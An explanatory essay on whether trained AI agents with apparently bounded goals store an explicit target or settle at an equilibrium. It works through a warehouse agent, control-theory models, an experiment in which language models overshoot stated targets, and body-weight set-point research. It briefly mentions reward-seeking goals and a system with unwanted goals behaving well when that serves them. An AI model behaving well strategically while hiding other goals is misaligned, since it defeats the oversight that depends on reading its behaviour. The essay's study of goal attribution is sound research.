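# Explicit targets and emergent equilibria in trained agents that appear to have bounded goals

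## The question: does the agent aim at a level or come to rest there?

A bounded goal can be satisfied by a limited amount of something, so more is not always better. A shopper who needs two litres of milk has a bounded goal, unlike a miser who wants as much money as possible. Some trained AI systems behave as though they had bounded goals, gathering, spending or producing up to some amount and then stopping. Their behaviour often isn't enough to establish whether anything inside them corresponds to that amount.

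In an invented example, a software agent buys goods for a warehouse. Its developers trained it by reward, meaning they gave its results a numerical score and adjusted the agent so that high-scoring behavior became more frequent. The trained agent buys goods until the warehouse holds about 100 units, then orders only enough to replace what leaves.

An agent that keeps a warehouse's stock at 100 units may represent that number internally as a target and act to close the gap between the stock and the target. Or it may contain no such target, and the stock may settle at 100 because the pressures that raise it and the pressures that lower it balance there. The two agents look the same under ordinary conditions, but they may behave very differently if storage gets cheaper or the goods start to spoil faster.

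### A thermostat and a lake

The thermostat is the textbook example of a target. When someone sets the dial to 20 degrees, the device measures the room's temperature, compares it with the dial setting, and switches the heating on if the room is colder. The position of the dial physically represents the target, and turning the dial is enough to change the temperature at which the room ends up. Engineers call such a reference level a set point, and the part that computes the difference a comparator. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion page to Karl Åström and Richard Murray's textbook on control engineering, lists thermostats among the early examples of feedback and explains that a system that measures the gap between actual and desired values can correct it, and so can keep working when conditions change.

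In the obesity research paper *Set points, settling points and some alternative models*, Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues (2011) describe a lake that gains water from rain in the hills and loses it through an outlet. The deeper the water at the outlet, the faster it runs out, so the lake rises until outflow equals rainfall and then stays at that level. The more rain there is, the higher the lake settles. This level is a settling point, which requires only a flow that does not depend on the level and another that does.

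Nothing regulates the volume of a lake that is fed by rain and drains through an outlet. Still, if someone pumps out a tenth of the water, the lake will return to its old level as long as the rain keeps up. An onlooker who didn't know about the outlet might conclude that the lake had a target depth and corrected departures from it. Speakman and colleagues warn against making the same mistake about dieters who regain the weight they lost.

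Both the thermostat and the lake have feedback. FBSwiki defines feedback as an interaction in which two or more changing systems influence each other, and the lake qualifies because depth drives outflow and outflow changes depth. Unlike the thermostat, the lake has no reference level and nothing that compares the water with one.

### What reward leaves behind

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out tasks of several steps and act on its environment with little or no human oversight. This definition assumes that the agent has goals. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from reward by trial and error. According to *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, the environment sends the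 agent a single number at each step, the reward, and this signal "defines the goal of a reinforcement learning problem". The goal therefore belongs to the problem, which the developers set, and it is an open question whether the trained system also contains that goal.

The system certainly contains a policy, a mapping from what the agent perceives to what it does. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, which consists of many simple arithmetic units whose connections have adjustable strengths, or weights. The network takes in the stock count and the prices, each unit computes a number (its activation), and the last units determine what the agent orders. Training runs the policy, collects the reward, and shifts the weights slightly to make the actions that came before high reward more probable. This method is called gradient training because it calculates the gradient, which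 gives the direction in which to shift each weight. After many rounds the developers usually freeze the weights, and the agent then buys stock without receiving any reward.

Reward therefore shapes the policy without necessarily being copied into it, so the reward function alone does not show what the network computes. Suppose the developers reward profit, meaning sales less storage and spoilage. That formula does not contain the number 100, but the network may still learn to store it, because filling up to 100 was always best under the training conditions. Suppose instead that the developers penalize every unit above or below 100. The network may still not store that number if the shelf was always full at the right level during training and detecting a full shelf was enough to know when to stop.

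Researchers disagree about how closely the goals of trained systems follow their reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* sets out the main positions. Some people expect powerful AIs to pursue reward for its own sake, others hold that reward "chisels" a mixture of context-dependent patterns into the system, and others think training could produce almost any long-term goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives two reasons to take reward-seeking seriously. Reward is a simple goal, and pursuing it takes no unnecessary intermediate reasoning. The objection is that training mostly strengthens computations the network already performs, and a network that has been tracking shelves and prices performs no computations about reward. This objection is weaker for language models, which have met the concept of reward in text before reinforcement learning begins.

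The case of the stock-keeping agent does not depend on how this dispute is resolved, because every side accepts that different inner workings can earn the same high reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the post that sets out those positions, argues that very similar behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what drove the behaviour. The difference matters in deployment because conditions there seldom match those in training exactly. This mismatch is called distribution shift, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls it especially difficult for agents, because their own actions change the environment and create feedback loops. For example, a buyer large enough to drive up the price of what it buys will create conditions it never met in training.

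### Four candidates

People sometimes use "emergent equilibrium" for any level where an agent comes to rest without having that level as a target. The term covers three mechanisms that have little in common: a run-time trade-off, a fixed stopping habit and a balance of outside pressures. With the represented target, there are four possible explanations for why the agent comes to rest at 100 units.

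A *represented target* is an internal variable that encodes the desired level, that the agent compares with the current level, and that affects the agent's behaviour when an experimenter changes it alone. In the warehouse, some pattern of activations would encode 100, and the network would subtract the current count from 100 and order the difference. If an experimenter changed only that pattern, so that it encoded 130, the agent would fill the warehouse to 130.

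In a *run-time trade-off*, the agent weighs current benefits against current costs and stores no desired level. The first few units of stock are worth a lot because they prevent empty shelves. The fiftieth is worth less, and the hundredth earns about what it costs to keep, so the agent stops buying. That stopping point will change when the costs do. *Introduction* offers an industrial counterpart, a petroleum refinery controller that uses stated marginal costs to balance yield, cost and quality, and can depart from the set points the engineers first proposed. A controller that kept to its set points might run at the same temperatures and pressures as this one for weeks, but if one of those costs changed, only the cost-based controller would adjust.

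A *fixed stopping habit* is a learned rule that stops the agent on a familiar cue, whatever the costs or consequences. Suppose the training warehouse had five bays of 20 places each, and the policy learned to stop ordering when the fifth bay looked full. The agent would still stop there if storage became free or ruinously expensive. In a building with five bays of 10 places each, it would stop at 50 instead of 100. In Sutton and Barto's chapter, a policy may be a simple lookup table or may involve extensive computation such as a search, so the definition covers both this mechanism and the run-time trade-off.

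A cue can steer a real model even when following it brings no benefit. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model find its way through a grid to a goal square. Some of the grids contained a key but no door for it to open. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The key attracted the model rather than making it stop, and the experiment does not establish that a stored rule caused this. Still, an agent that stops at the fifth bay would be making the same kind of error.

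Under a *balance of outside pressures*, the agent's push and the environment's resistance together set the level, and the agent does not regulate it. For example, a policy might order 10 units every day regardless of how much stock is in the warehouse, while a tenth of the stock leaves each day through sales and spoilage. At 40 units, 10 arrive and 4 leave, so the stock grows until it reaches 100, where 10 arrive and 10 leave. The agent would not need to see the stock. If losses fell to a twentieth a day, the stock would rise to 200 and the orders would stay the same. The lake illustrates this mechanism well, but it is a poor picture of the run-time trade-off, where the balancing happens inside the agent's own calculation.

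An agent can also have an explicit target but come to rest at a different level. For example, it might store a target of 120 units and order half the shortfall each day. If a tenth of the stock leaves daily, the stock settles at 100, where the agent orders 10 units and loses 10. This is common in simple controllers because, as FBSwiki notes, a correction proportional to the error does not by itself bring the error to zero. A researcher who searched inside this agent for the number 100 would be looking for the wrong number, since the stored target is 120.

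### How far behaviour goes

One published experiment resembles the warehouse example. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to keep a level near a stated target for 100 steps while random changes pushed it up and down. At each step, the model replied with the number of units to add. Each unit added earned a small reward, but a level more than 10 units from the target brought a much larger penalty. Both models largely succeeded.

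The next version of the task had two independent levels, each with a target of 100. In this version, both models sometimes drove one level far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both levels sensibly until about step 41, then began adding to the second whether or not it was below target. By step 100, the second level was 227 units over its target and the first was 5 over. In another run, the excess reached nearly 11,000 units.

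Anyone who had watched only the first forty steps, or only the single-level task, would have concluded that these models had a bounded goal. We can't tell from the failure what they had instead. Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several hypotheses, including that the models start to continue the pattern of their own recent answers and that they fall back on maximising when unsure, but they present their results as evidence about behaviour, not mechanism. The experiment also differs from the warehouse in that the target was in the prompt, so the models were following a bounded goal that someone had described to them, whereas the stock-keeping agent acquired its moderation through training. Both models are also old and small by the standards of late 2026.

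A failure like this one can also mislead in the other direction. Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent may have a goal but consistently fail to achieve it because it lacks the skill, and that a system with unwanted goals may behave well when doing so serves those goals. They find no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents. Their approach combines behavioural tests with probes, which are simple models trained to read a quantity from a network's activations.

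### Body weight as a comparison

Obesity researchers have spent decades on the same question about body fat. Speakman and colleagues calculate that an average western European man of 45 uses about 5,180 megajoules of energy a year and, since he typically gains half a kilogram, eats only about 0.27% more than he uses, although the two may match poorly on any single day. Such figures don't by themselves show that the body contains a finely tuned controller, though many people infer one, just as a steady stock of goods doesn't show that an agent stores a target of 100. Researchers still dispute what the controller is and whether it involves a set point at all. Weight is a useful comparison because researchers have also underfed volunteers, overfed them and injected them with hormones, and recorded how the body responded. The comparison is limited, first, because experimenters can roughly copy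 a neural network, read the state of every unit and rewrite one quantity while it runs. Nobody can do this with a living brain, so AI research has access to evidence that physiology does not. Second, natural selection works on whole organisms through the offspring they leave, while gradient training repeatedly adjusts the weights inside a single network. *Introduction* separates evolutionary methods, which try out fixed policies and carry over the best with random variations, from methods that learn while interacting with the environment. A good argument that evolution would have favoured a set point for fat is therefore only a weak reason to expect that training would build one for stock.

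## How a target and a balance can produce the same level

Simple algebra shows how closely an agent with a target can resemble a warehouse that fills up until losses match deliveries. Suppose a supplier delivers a fixed u units every day, regardless of the stock x, and a share k of the stock leaves each day through sales and spoilage. The stock then changes at a rate of dx/dt = u − kx units a day, which is deliveries minus losses.

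### Three warehouses that rest at 100

In the first warehouse, nobody adjusts the deliveries:

dx/dt = u − kx

The stock stops changing when deliveries equal losses, at x = u/k. If 20 units arrive each day and a fifth of the stock leaves each day, the stock settles at 100. This is a passive system, like the lake. Confusingly, engineers call such processes "self-regulating". *Process characteristics*, a text on industrial control, applies the term to liquid flow and many other processes that settle without a controller.

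The second warehouse has the same supplier and the same losses, plus an agent with a target of r units. Each day the agent orders extra goods in proportion to any shortfall, or cancels part of the delivery in proportion to any excess:

dx/dt = u − kx + g(r − x)

The gain g is the size of the correction for each unit of error. With r = 100 and g = 0.8, an agent that finds 90 units in stock orders 8 more. Engineers call this proportional control. The stock settles at (u + gr)/(k + g), which is (20 + 80)/(0.2 + 0.8), or 100.

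This controller holds the stock exactly at its target of 100 only because the supplier happens to deliver the 20 units a day that a stock of that size loses. Without the supplier, the stock would settle at 80. Åström and Murray (2020) explain in *Feedback Systems* that an engineer can close such a gap by adding a constant input, but has to know the process precisely to pick the right constant.

In the third warehouse, the agent keeps a running total of past shortfalls and excesses, and this total sets its daily correction, z:

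dx/dt = u − kx + z

dz/dt = h(r − x)

Here h determines how fast the total builds up. This is integral control, and if the stock settles, it settles at r. Åström and Murray give a short proof. If the stock came to rest anywhere else, an error would remain, the running total would keep growing, and the orders would keep changing, so the stock could not be at rest. The proof works for any u and k, even if the process is nonlinear.

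So r appears in two of these systems but not in the other. In *Jack Davis and David Wirtshafter on Settling Points and Parsimony*, a commentary on a 1977 paper about body weight, Geary (2018) describes a set point as an input to a system and a settling point as an output. In the passive warehouse, 100 is an output, the result of dividing 20 by 0.2.

A steady stock of 100 is consistent with all three warehouses, including the one that nothing regulates. *Revisiting concepts of thermal physiology* (Mitchell, Fuller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Antarctic icefish whose body temperature varies less than that of large mammals because the fish lives in water of constant temperature. *The Rise and Fall of Physiological Theories* describes a model in which people eat and burn random amounts of energy each day, and burn more as they get heavier. Their weight stays fairly constant despite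 the daily variation, even though their weight doesn't affect how much they eat.

Even in a system with a regulator, the steadiest quantity may not be the one being regulated. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a vacuum flask in a water bath. A thermostat controls the bath's temperature. It never measures the water in the flask, but that water's temperature varies less because the flask insulates it.

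### Ten more units a day

Suppose the supplier permanently increases deliveries from 20 to 30 units a day. The passive warehouse's level rises by half, to 150, because its inflow rose by half. The proportional controller settles at 110 and the integral controller at 100.

The proportional controller stops short of its target of 100 because arrivals and departures balance at 110. At that level, it cancels 8 of the 30 units, so 22 arrive and 22 leave. At 100, it would cancel nothing, so 30 units would arrive, only 20 would leave, and the stock would rise again.

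Mitchell and colleagues make the same point about panting, which an animal can sustain only while its body temperature stays raised. They use "set-point" for the threshold at which a corrective response begins, and "operating point" for the level at which the system settles under a load. They argue that much of the confusion about body temperature comes from mixing up the two. In the second warehouse, the set-point is 100 and the operating point is 110.

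The compensation ratio measures how much of a disturbance a system cancels. It is 1 minus the observed shift divided by the shift without correction. The level shifted by 50 units in the passive warehouse and by 10 under the proportional controller, so the proportional controller's ratio is 1 − 10/50, or 0.8. In symbols, this ratio is g/(k + g). The integral controller has a ratio of 1 and the passive warehouse a ratio of 0.

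A higher gain brings the ratio closer to 1 without reaching it. A gain of 1.8 would give 0.9, and 19.8 would give 0.99. In practice, delays limit how high the gain can be. Åström and Murray give an example of a slower process with several stages, where gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 50%, 33% and 17%. The system also oscillates more as the gain rises, and at a gain of 8 it becomes unstable.

Polidori, Sanghvi and colleagues (2016) provide a rough real-world comparison in *How strongly does appetite counter weight loss?* They estimated that, for each kilogram lost, patients on a drug that made them lose sugar in their urine ate about 100 kcal a day more, over three times the fall in their energy use. If that fall were entirely passive, appetite would have a compensation ratio of at least 0.75.

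The ratio compares resting levels, so the experimenter has to wait for the stocks to settle. If h is 0.05, the integral controller's stock climbs to about 126 between the fifth and sixth days after the deliveries increase. At that point the passive warehouse holds about 133, and the proportional controller's stock is already close to 110. The integral controller's stock then takes more than a month to settle to within one unit of 100. Someone who measured all three after five days would rank the integral controller well below the proportional one.

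A ratio of 1 rules out the simple passive system but doesn't prove integral control. A building with 100 places would also stay at 100 when deliveries rose to 30, because staff would have to turn the surplus away. Cutting deliveries to 15 would distinguish the two, because the building's stock would fall to 75, while the integral controller would order more goods and bring its stock back to 100.

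### After a theft

A temporary displacement is a different kind of test. Suppose thieves take 40 units in one night and deliveries then continue at 20 a day. In the passive warehouse, the stock recovers because fewer units leave when there are fewer on the shelves. The gap shrinks as e^(−kt), with a time constant (the time it takes to shrink to about 37% of its size) of 1/k, or 5 days. After 5 days, the stock is back to about 85. With the proportional controller, the time constant is 1/(k + g), or 1 day, so the stock gets back to about 85 in a day.

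Both warehouses return to 100, so the return is no more evidence of a target here than it was in the lake.

Speed of recovery is not reliable evidence of a target. The controller recovers five times as fast, but the integral controller, which holds its level best against a lasting change, is the slowest of the three to settle. With h at 0.05, its stock returns to 100 in under six days, overshoots to about 113 on the eleventh, and then swings around 100, with the swings dying away on a time constant of 10 days. The course notes *PI control* derive this result for a process of the same form. Once the gain is high enough to cause oscillation, a purely integral controller settles at half the speed of the process left alone, and raising the gain further adds oscillation but not speed. Engineers usually avoid this by combining proportional and integral control. Åström and Murray cite a survey of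 more than 100 boiler and turbine units in Guangdong, where 94.4% of the controllers were of this combined type.

Recovery speed is useful when the experimenter knows how fast the stock would recover without correction. If losses alone would take 5 days to close most of the gap and the stock closes it in one day, something else must be speeding the recovery. Without that baseline, a time constant of one day only means that k + g equals 1.

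### One equation, two warehouses

This uncertainty about k and g is more serious than it looks. With the numbers filled in, the proportional controller's equation is

dx/dt = 20 − 0.2x + 0.8(100 − x) = 100 − x

A fourth warehouse has no agent. Each day 100 units of fresh food arrive, and a unit stays about a day on average, so k = 1. The equation is also dx/dt = 100 − x, but here the 100 is a delivery rate rather than a stock level.

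This strong passive system and the proportional controller rest at the same level and recover from a theft along the same curve. If the supplier adds 10 units a day, the stock in both rises to 110. Any pattern of extra deliveries or removals produces the same stock in both at every moment, because the same equation governs the stock in each. More data of this kind will therefore not distinguish the two systems.

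The compensation ratio doesn't solve the problem, because it depends on how much the level would have risen without correction. In the controller, the level would have risen by 50, so a rise of 10 gives a ratio of 0.8. In the strong passive system, it would have risen by 10 anyway, so the ratio is 0. An experimenter who assumed a loss rate of 0.2 would calculate 0.8 for both.

*Graph-based sufficient conditions for indistinguishability of linear compartmental models* (2023) calls two models indistinguishable if, for any choice of parameters in one, some choice of parameters in the other yields the same dynamics, and vice versa. Passive systems and proportional controllers meet this definition when only the stock is visible. From the stock alone, one can work out the sums k + g and u + gr, but not the separate terms in each sum.

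The target's value is therefore uncertain, as is its existence. An agent with a target of 125, a gain of 0.8, a loss rate of 0.2 and no supplier also obeys dx/dt = 100 − x. So does one with a target of 120, a gain of 0.5, a loss rate of 0.5 and a supplier who brings 40 units a day. *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (2026) proves a similar result for two quantities that stimulate each other and decay at different rates. Measuring only one of them gives the sum of the two decay rates, but not each rate.

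The same ambiguity exists in physical devices. Mitchell and colleagues describe a water tank with floats on levers that open an inlet valve when the water is low and an outlet valve when it is high. If extra water flows in, the level rises until the outlet carries off the excess, stays raised while the extra inflow lasts, and then returns to where it was. The tank behaves like a proportional controller, but Mitchell and colleagues find nothing in it that sets a target water level.

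One response is to prefer the simpler account. According to Geary, David Wirtshafter and John Davis argued in a 1977 paper that a model of body weight without a set point was preferable because it was simpler and could explain the available data. They added that only discovering the neural process behind a set point would justify assuming one. Preferring the simpler model is reasonable when the available data can't distinguish between the two, but it is no reason to stop collecting data that could.

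### Measurements and edits that separate them

The two warehouses differ in how many goods pass through them. At a stock of 100, the controller's warehouse loses 20 units a day and the strong passive one loses 100, so someone can tell them apart by counting the outgoing units. This extra information is usually available, because warehouse agents' orders and sales are recorded.

Changing the loss rate also works. Doubling it raises k from 0.2 to 0.4 in the controller's warehouse, which settles at about 83, and from 1 to 2 in the strong passive one, which settles at 50. Unlike adding or removing goods, this scales a part of the system that differs between the two warehouses. *Examining the impact of forcing function inputs on structural identifiability* (2024) studies this approach, in which an experimenter scales a parameter by a known input or replaces it with one, and finds that it resolves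 some ambiguities but leaves others. It can fail here if only part of the loss is changed. Suppose a passive warehouse receives 100 units a day and has two exits, one with a loss rate of 0.2 and another, unnoticed, with a loss rate of 0.8. Doubling the loss rate of the first exit brings the stock to about 83, the same level as in the controller's warehouse.

An experimenter with access to the agent can stop its corrections by cutting the feedback path. When deliveries are 20 a day, the stock stays at 100 after the cut, because the agent was not correcting anything at that level. The experimenter therefore has to combine the cut with a disturbance. With deliveries at 30, the stock rises from 110 to 150 once the corrections stop. The strong passive system has no corrections to remove, so it stays at 110.

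All this would show that the agent's orders respond to the stock and hold its level down, but not that the agent has a target. An agent that orders 0.8(100 − x) places exactly the same orders as one that computes 80 − 0.8x, a rule that contains no 100. The way to test whether the r in an equation corresponds to anything in the system is to change r alone. Raising it from 100 to 130 moves the proportional controller's resting level to 124 and the integral controller's to 130.

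| | Passive | Proportional | Integral (h = 0.05) | Strong passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting level at first | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Time constant of recovery, in days | 5 | 1 | 10, with oscillation | 1 |
| Resting level with 10 more units a day | 150 | 110 | 100 | 110 |
| The same, with the agent's corrections removed | 150 | 150 | 150 | 110 |
| Resting level after raising only the target to 130 | No target to raise | 124 | 130 | No target to raise |

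The move to 124 counts as evidence only if the experimenter knows which part changed. An extra 24 units a day from the supplier would have had the same effect on the stock of both the proportional controller and the strong passive system. In the tank, changing the length of a lever changes the level at which the water settles, though the tank contains no target. Rats with damage to the lateral hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, present the same difficulty. They settle at a lower weight and return to it after experimenters force them away. A lowered set point could explain this, but Geary reports that Wirtshafter and Davis showed their model could produce the same weights without a set point, if the damage strengthened the feedback from body weight or weakened the process that turns signals into weight.

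### When corrections reach their limit

The equations so far allow corrections of any size, but real controllers have limits. A valve can only open so far, and a supplier may refuse to cancel more than a certain number of units. Åström and Murray point out that once a controller reaches such a limit, the feedback loop is broken, because the controller's output stays at the limit however the controlled quantity changes.

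Suppose the warehouse supplier accepts at most 15 cancellations a day, and deliveries rise to 50 a day. Without the limit, the stock would settle at 130 under the proportional controller and 100 under the integral controller. With the limit, it settles at 175 under both, where 35 units arrive and 35 leave each day. Another 10 deliveries a day would raise it to 225 under both, the same 50-unit rise as in the passive warehouse. An experimenter who tested only this last increase would measure a compensation ratio of 0 in both systems, even though both have a target.

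Integral control can also overshoot its target after a disturbance ends. In Åström and Murray's simulation, a car on cruise control meets a hill so steep that it slows down even at full throttle. The accumulated error keeps growing until the car returns to its set speed, about 20 seconds later. By then the total is so large that it holds the throttle fully open, and the car speeds well past its target before settling about 15 seconds after that. Engineers call this windup and usually design controllers to prevent it. A warehouse agent without such protection could keep cancelling 15 units a day after deliveries had returned to 20, and its stock would sink towards 25.

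Some controllers do nothing within a certain range. In some models of body weight, for example, regulation begins only above an upper threshold or below a lower one. A disturbance that is too small won't trigger such a controller, and one that is too large will overwhelm it, so anyone testing an AI agent with disturbances needs to try several sizes in both directions.

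## Models of body weight, from set point to settling point

In 1953 the British physiologist Gordon Kennedy proposed that the body controls its fat much as a thermostat controls room temperature. In his model, fat tissue releases a signal, the brain compares that signal with a target level of fatness, and any difference changes how much the animal eats or how much energy it burns. Kennedy called this a "lipostat" and placed the comparison in the hypothalamus. According to *The Rise and Fall of Physiological Theories*, by David Levitsky and colleagues, Kennedy never used the term "set point", though the theory now goes by that name.

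The set-point theory took about ten years to win wide acceptance. Researchers then replaced the single set point with several so that the theory could also cover animals whose weight changes with the seasons. They still didn't know what the signal from fat was, and early candidates, such as progesterone and glycerol, failed further tests.

### A passive account in numbers

In 1977, Wirtshafter and Davis published a model of body weight that had no target, and so did Payne and Dugdale. Payne and Dugdale started from the fact that a heavier body takes more energy to maintain. If people eat more than they burn, they gain weight, their energy needs rise, and the surplus shrinks until it is gone.

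Speakman and colleagues illustrate this with a person who weighs 70 kg and both eats and burns 12 MJ a day, or about 2,900 kcal. The person then cuts intake to 9 MJ a day. At first the body makes up the missing 3 MJ by burning its own fat and lean tissue. As the body loses tissue, it needs less energy to maintain what remains, so daily expenditure falls. Weight loss stops when expenditure reaches 9 MJ.

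Suppose for simplicity that expenditure is proportional to weight. The person's weight W then changes at a rate of

dW/dt = (I − eW)/ρ

where I is the daily energy intake, e is the energy burned per kilogram each day (12/70, or about 0.17 MJ) and ρ is the energy stored in a kilogram of body weight. Speakman and colleagues estimate that half a kilogram of gained weight contains 13.8 MJ, which makes ρ about 28 MJ. On 9 MJ a day the weight settles at 52.5 kg. The time constant is ρ/e, or roughly 160 days, so the person would weigh about 59 kg after 160 days and 54 kg after a year. Real expenditure isn't strictly proportional to weight, but the example shows how slow the passive process is.

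If the person goes back to eating 12 MJ a day, intake at first exceeds expenditure by 3 MJ, and weight climbs until it reaches 70 kg. It stops there because a body of this kind burns 12 MJ a day at that weight. Like the onlooker at the lake, an observer might mistake this return for the defence of a target.

These models assume that a dieter returns to exactly the old body. Chow and Hall (2008), in *The Dynamics of Human Body Weight Change*, showed that models of this kind fall into two classes. In one, a fixed diet leads to a single weight and a single mix of fat and lean tissue. In the other, infinitely many mixes are possible on the same diet, so a dieter might end up with a different body. Chow and Hall found that existing data could not distinguish between them.

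The same equation shows how steady weight can be in Levitsky and colleagues' model of random eating and expenditure. If the random part of the 70 kg person's daily energy balance has a standard deviation of 3 MJ, a quarter of what the person eats in a day, a typical daily fluctuation changes their weight by about 0.11 kg. If expenditure didn't depend on weight, these changes would accumulate, and weight would typically be about 2 kg away from 70 kg after one year and 6.6 kg away after ten. Because expenditure does depend on weight, each change fades over the following months, and the typical deviation never gets much beyond 1 kg.

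*Body weight regulation models in humans* (Fernández-Verdejo, Ravussin and Galgani, 2025) notes that most adults' weight fluctuates by less than 5%, and that this stability doesn't require a feedback mechanism acting on intake or output.

### Leptin supplies a signal

The set point theory gained its strongest support in 1994, when Jeffrey Friedman's group identified leptin, a hormone that fat cells produce. Mice that cannot make leptin overeat, burn little energy and become obese, and daily injections of it reverse all three. More fat generally means more leptin in the blood, and the hypothalamus has receptors for it, so leptin seemed to be Kennedy's missing signal.

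Most people with obesity, however, have plenty of leptin. By 2008, a worldwide search had found only 12 patients with leptin deficiency. Supporters of the set point replied that in obesity the brain stops responding properly to the hormone, a condition they called leptin resistance. Timing was also a problem, because leptin falls much faster than fat during a fast and recovers almost as soon as eating resumes. Speakman and colleagues compare this to a thermostat whose sensor someone keeps dousing with hot and cold water. They accept that such a system could work, perhaps by averaging the signal over a long period, but nobody has established that it does.

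Leptin is good evidence for a sensor, but a sensor is only one part of a set point system. The brain could respond to leptin without storing a desired level to compare it with. Speakman and Elmquist (2022), in *Obesity*, observe that knowledge of the brain circuits for feeding has grown enormously but has revealed little about how the brain might encode a set point.

### What "settling point" means

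Kennedy's critics did not all reject feedback from weight to appetite. A diagram of Wirtshafter and Davis's model in SSIB's *Ingestive Classics*, a series from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, has a constant sensory drive to eat, s, which stands for things like the taste and smell of food. A second signal, proportional to body weight, combines with this drive. If that signal subtracts h units of drive per kilogram, and each remaining unit of drive supports g kilograms, the weight settles where W = g(s − hW), which gives

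W = gs/(1 + gh)

The equation contains no target weight, but appetite still falls as weight rises. Better-tasting food raises s, and the weight settles higher. Like the warehouse rule "order 80 − 0.8x", the equation makes a correction without specifying a desired level.

Later authors have used "settling point" with nearly opposite meanings. Speakman and colleagues (2011) use the term for the passive system of the lake and the 12 MJ diet, in which food intake does not respond to weight at all. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues (2025) call that system the *dynamic equilibrium* model. They reserve "settling point" for a system that compensates for changes in weight, but too weakly to restore the old level, and they classify it among the models with a predetermined body weight.

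Speakman and Hall (2023) describe how control theory can bring these systems together, with the set point and dynamic equilibrium models at the two ends of a continuum of feedback gain. At zero gain, weight depends entirely on how much a person happens to eat and burn, while at very high gain it hardly changes, whatever the surroundings. The settling points of Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues lie in between. The gain measures how firmly the body resists a change in weight, but as the warehouse equations showed, we can't tell from it whether the body holds a reference level.

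### Models in which the level can move

Two further models combine feedback with a level that depends on circumstances. The first is the *Hall–Guo model*. *Obesity Energetics* (2017), a review by Hall and Guo, compared static, settling point and set point models and found that a set point fitted the data best. As Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues describe the model, the body has a set weight but resists overfeeding only weakly, and obesity develops because the set weight drifts upwards.

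The *operating point model* explains more explicitly why the level moves. *Rules for body fat interventions based on an operating point mechanism* (Bar, Karin and colleagues, 2023) draws two lines on a graph of food intake against fat. The diet line shows how much fat an animal ends up with on a fixed ration, so it rises with food. The appetite line shows how much an animal chooses to eat at each level of fat, and it falls as fat increases. The lines cross at one point, where the animal eats just enough to maintain the fat it has.

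Bar and colleagues estimated both lines from an experiment on rats, with food and fat measured relative to normal animals. The diet line was roughly fat = 1.56 × food − 0.49. In the simplest version of their model, the appetite line through the normal range is food = 1/fat. The lines cross close to normal, at fat = 1.03 and food = 0.97.

Suppose exercise or cold raises the energy the animal burns, so it has 0.3 less fat on any ration. The crossing moves to 0.91 for fat and 1.09 for food. If a drug instead makes the animal want a fifth less food at every level of fat, the crossing moves to 0.90 for fat and 0.89 for food. The animal loses about the same amount of fat in both cases, but it eats more in the first and less in the second. Bar and colleagues found this pattern across a large collection of rodent experiments. Exercise, cold and an overactive thyroid lowered fat and raised food intake,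 while leptin treatment and filling dietary fibre lowered both.

Bar and colleagues chose not to use either of the older names for the crossing. The crossing doesn't have to correspond to anything in the brain. The appetite line includes a constant for the leptin level at which the hormone has half its full effect. This constant influences where the animal's fat settles, but so do the energy content of its food and how much it exercises. An investigator who found the constant in the brain would still need the diet line to work out how fat the animal would become.

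The older *general model of intake regulation*, which Speakman and colleagues discuss, also has no set point for weight or intake, yet it predicts that the body will defend a level. It divides the influences on eating into compensated factors, such as a full stomach, which both affect intake and respond to it, and uncompensated factors, such as the company at dinner, which affect intake but don't respond to it. In a computer simulation, doubling one uncompensated factor made body weight oscillate and then settle 7% higher. Such a system behaves as though it had a set point while its surroundings are stable, restoring its weight after a loss, but it defends a new level if the surroundings change permanently.

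### The rise of obesity

The share of the world's adults with obesity rose from 4.6% in 1980 to 14.0% in 2019, according to figures cited by Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues. They define obesity as a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 30 or more. The human gene pool can't have changed much in forty years, so if the body strongly defended a genetically fixed set point, people's weight should have stayed roughly the same. Speakman and colleagues add that people tend to gain weight at college, after marriage and after moving from Asia to western countries. Obesity is also most common among poor people in rich countries and affluent people in developing ones, which is hard to explain from physiology alone.

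One reply is that the set point moves. *Molecular Mechanisms Against Successful Weight Loss and Promising Treatment Options in Obesity* describes evidence that it can shift upwards after a long period of overeating. Speakman and colleagues object that a level which depends on social class, marriage and television is not "set" in any useful sense. If the only sign of a raised set point is a raised weight, no weight could count against the theory. A moving set point is testable only if the theory also predicts something besides weight, as the operating point model does when it predicts whether an animal that has lost fat will eat more or less than before.

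The rise of obesity counts strongly against a set point with high gain or integral control, but less strongly against one with weak feedback. The warehouse's proportional controller kept its target of 100 while stock rose to 110, because more goods kept arriving. In the same way, cheap and plentiful food could push people's weight well above a target that had not moved.

Passive models easily explain the rise, since people who eat more or move less settle at a higher weight, but they explain hunger less well. They predict that a dieter returns to the old diet of 12 MJ, eats no more than that, and regains about three quarters of a kilogram in the first week. But volunteers whom researchers had half-starved ate more than they had before the experiment and regained weight quickly. Something was raising their intake, and a lake has no equivalent mechanism.

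The other standard objection to passive models concerns genes. Speakman and colleagues estimate that genes account for about 65% of the variation in BMI within a population, and they find it unclear how this fits a model in which the environment determines the settling point. This is less of a problem for passive models than overeating after starvation, because genes could affect the models' parameters, such as how much a person tends to eat in given surroundings and how much energy each kilogram burns. Variants of FTO, the first gene that genome-wide studies firmly linked to obesity, seem to act mainly on food intake.

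In a 2004 speech, the obesity researcher Jules Hirsch described a field in which physiologists and geneticists worked more or less independently of psychologists and nutritionists. Speakman and colleagues suggest that the two main models partly reflect this split, with researchers who studied hormones favoring set points and those who studied portion sizes favoring settling points.

### Two thresholds and a zone of indifference

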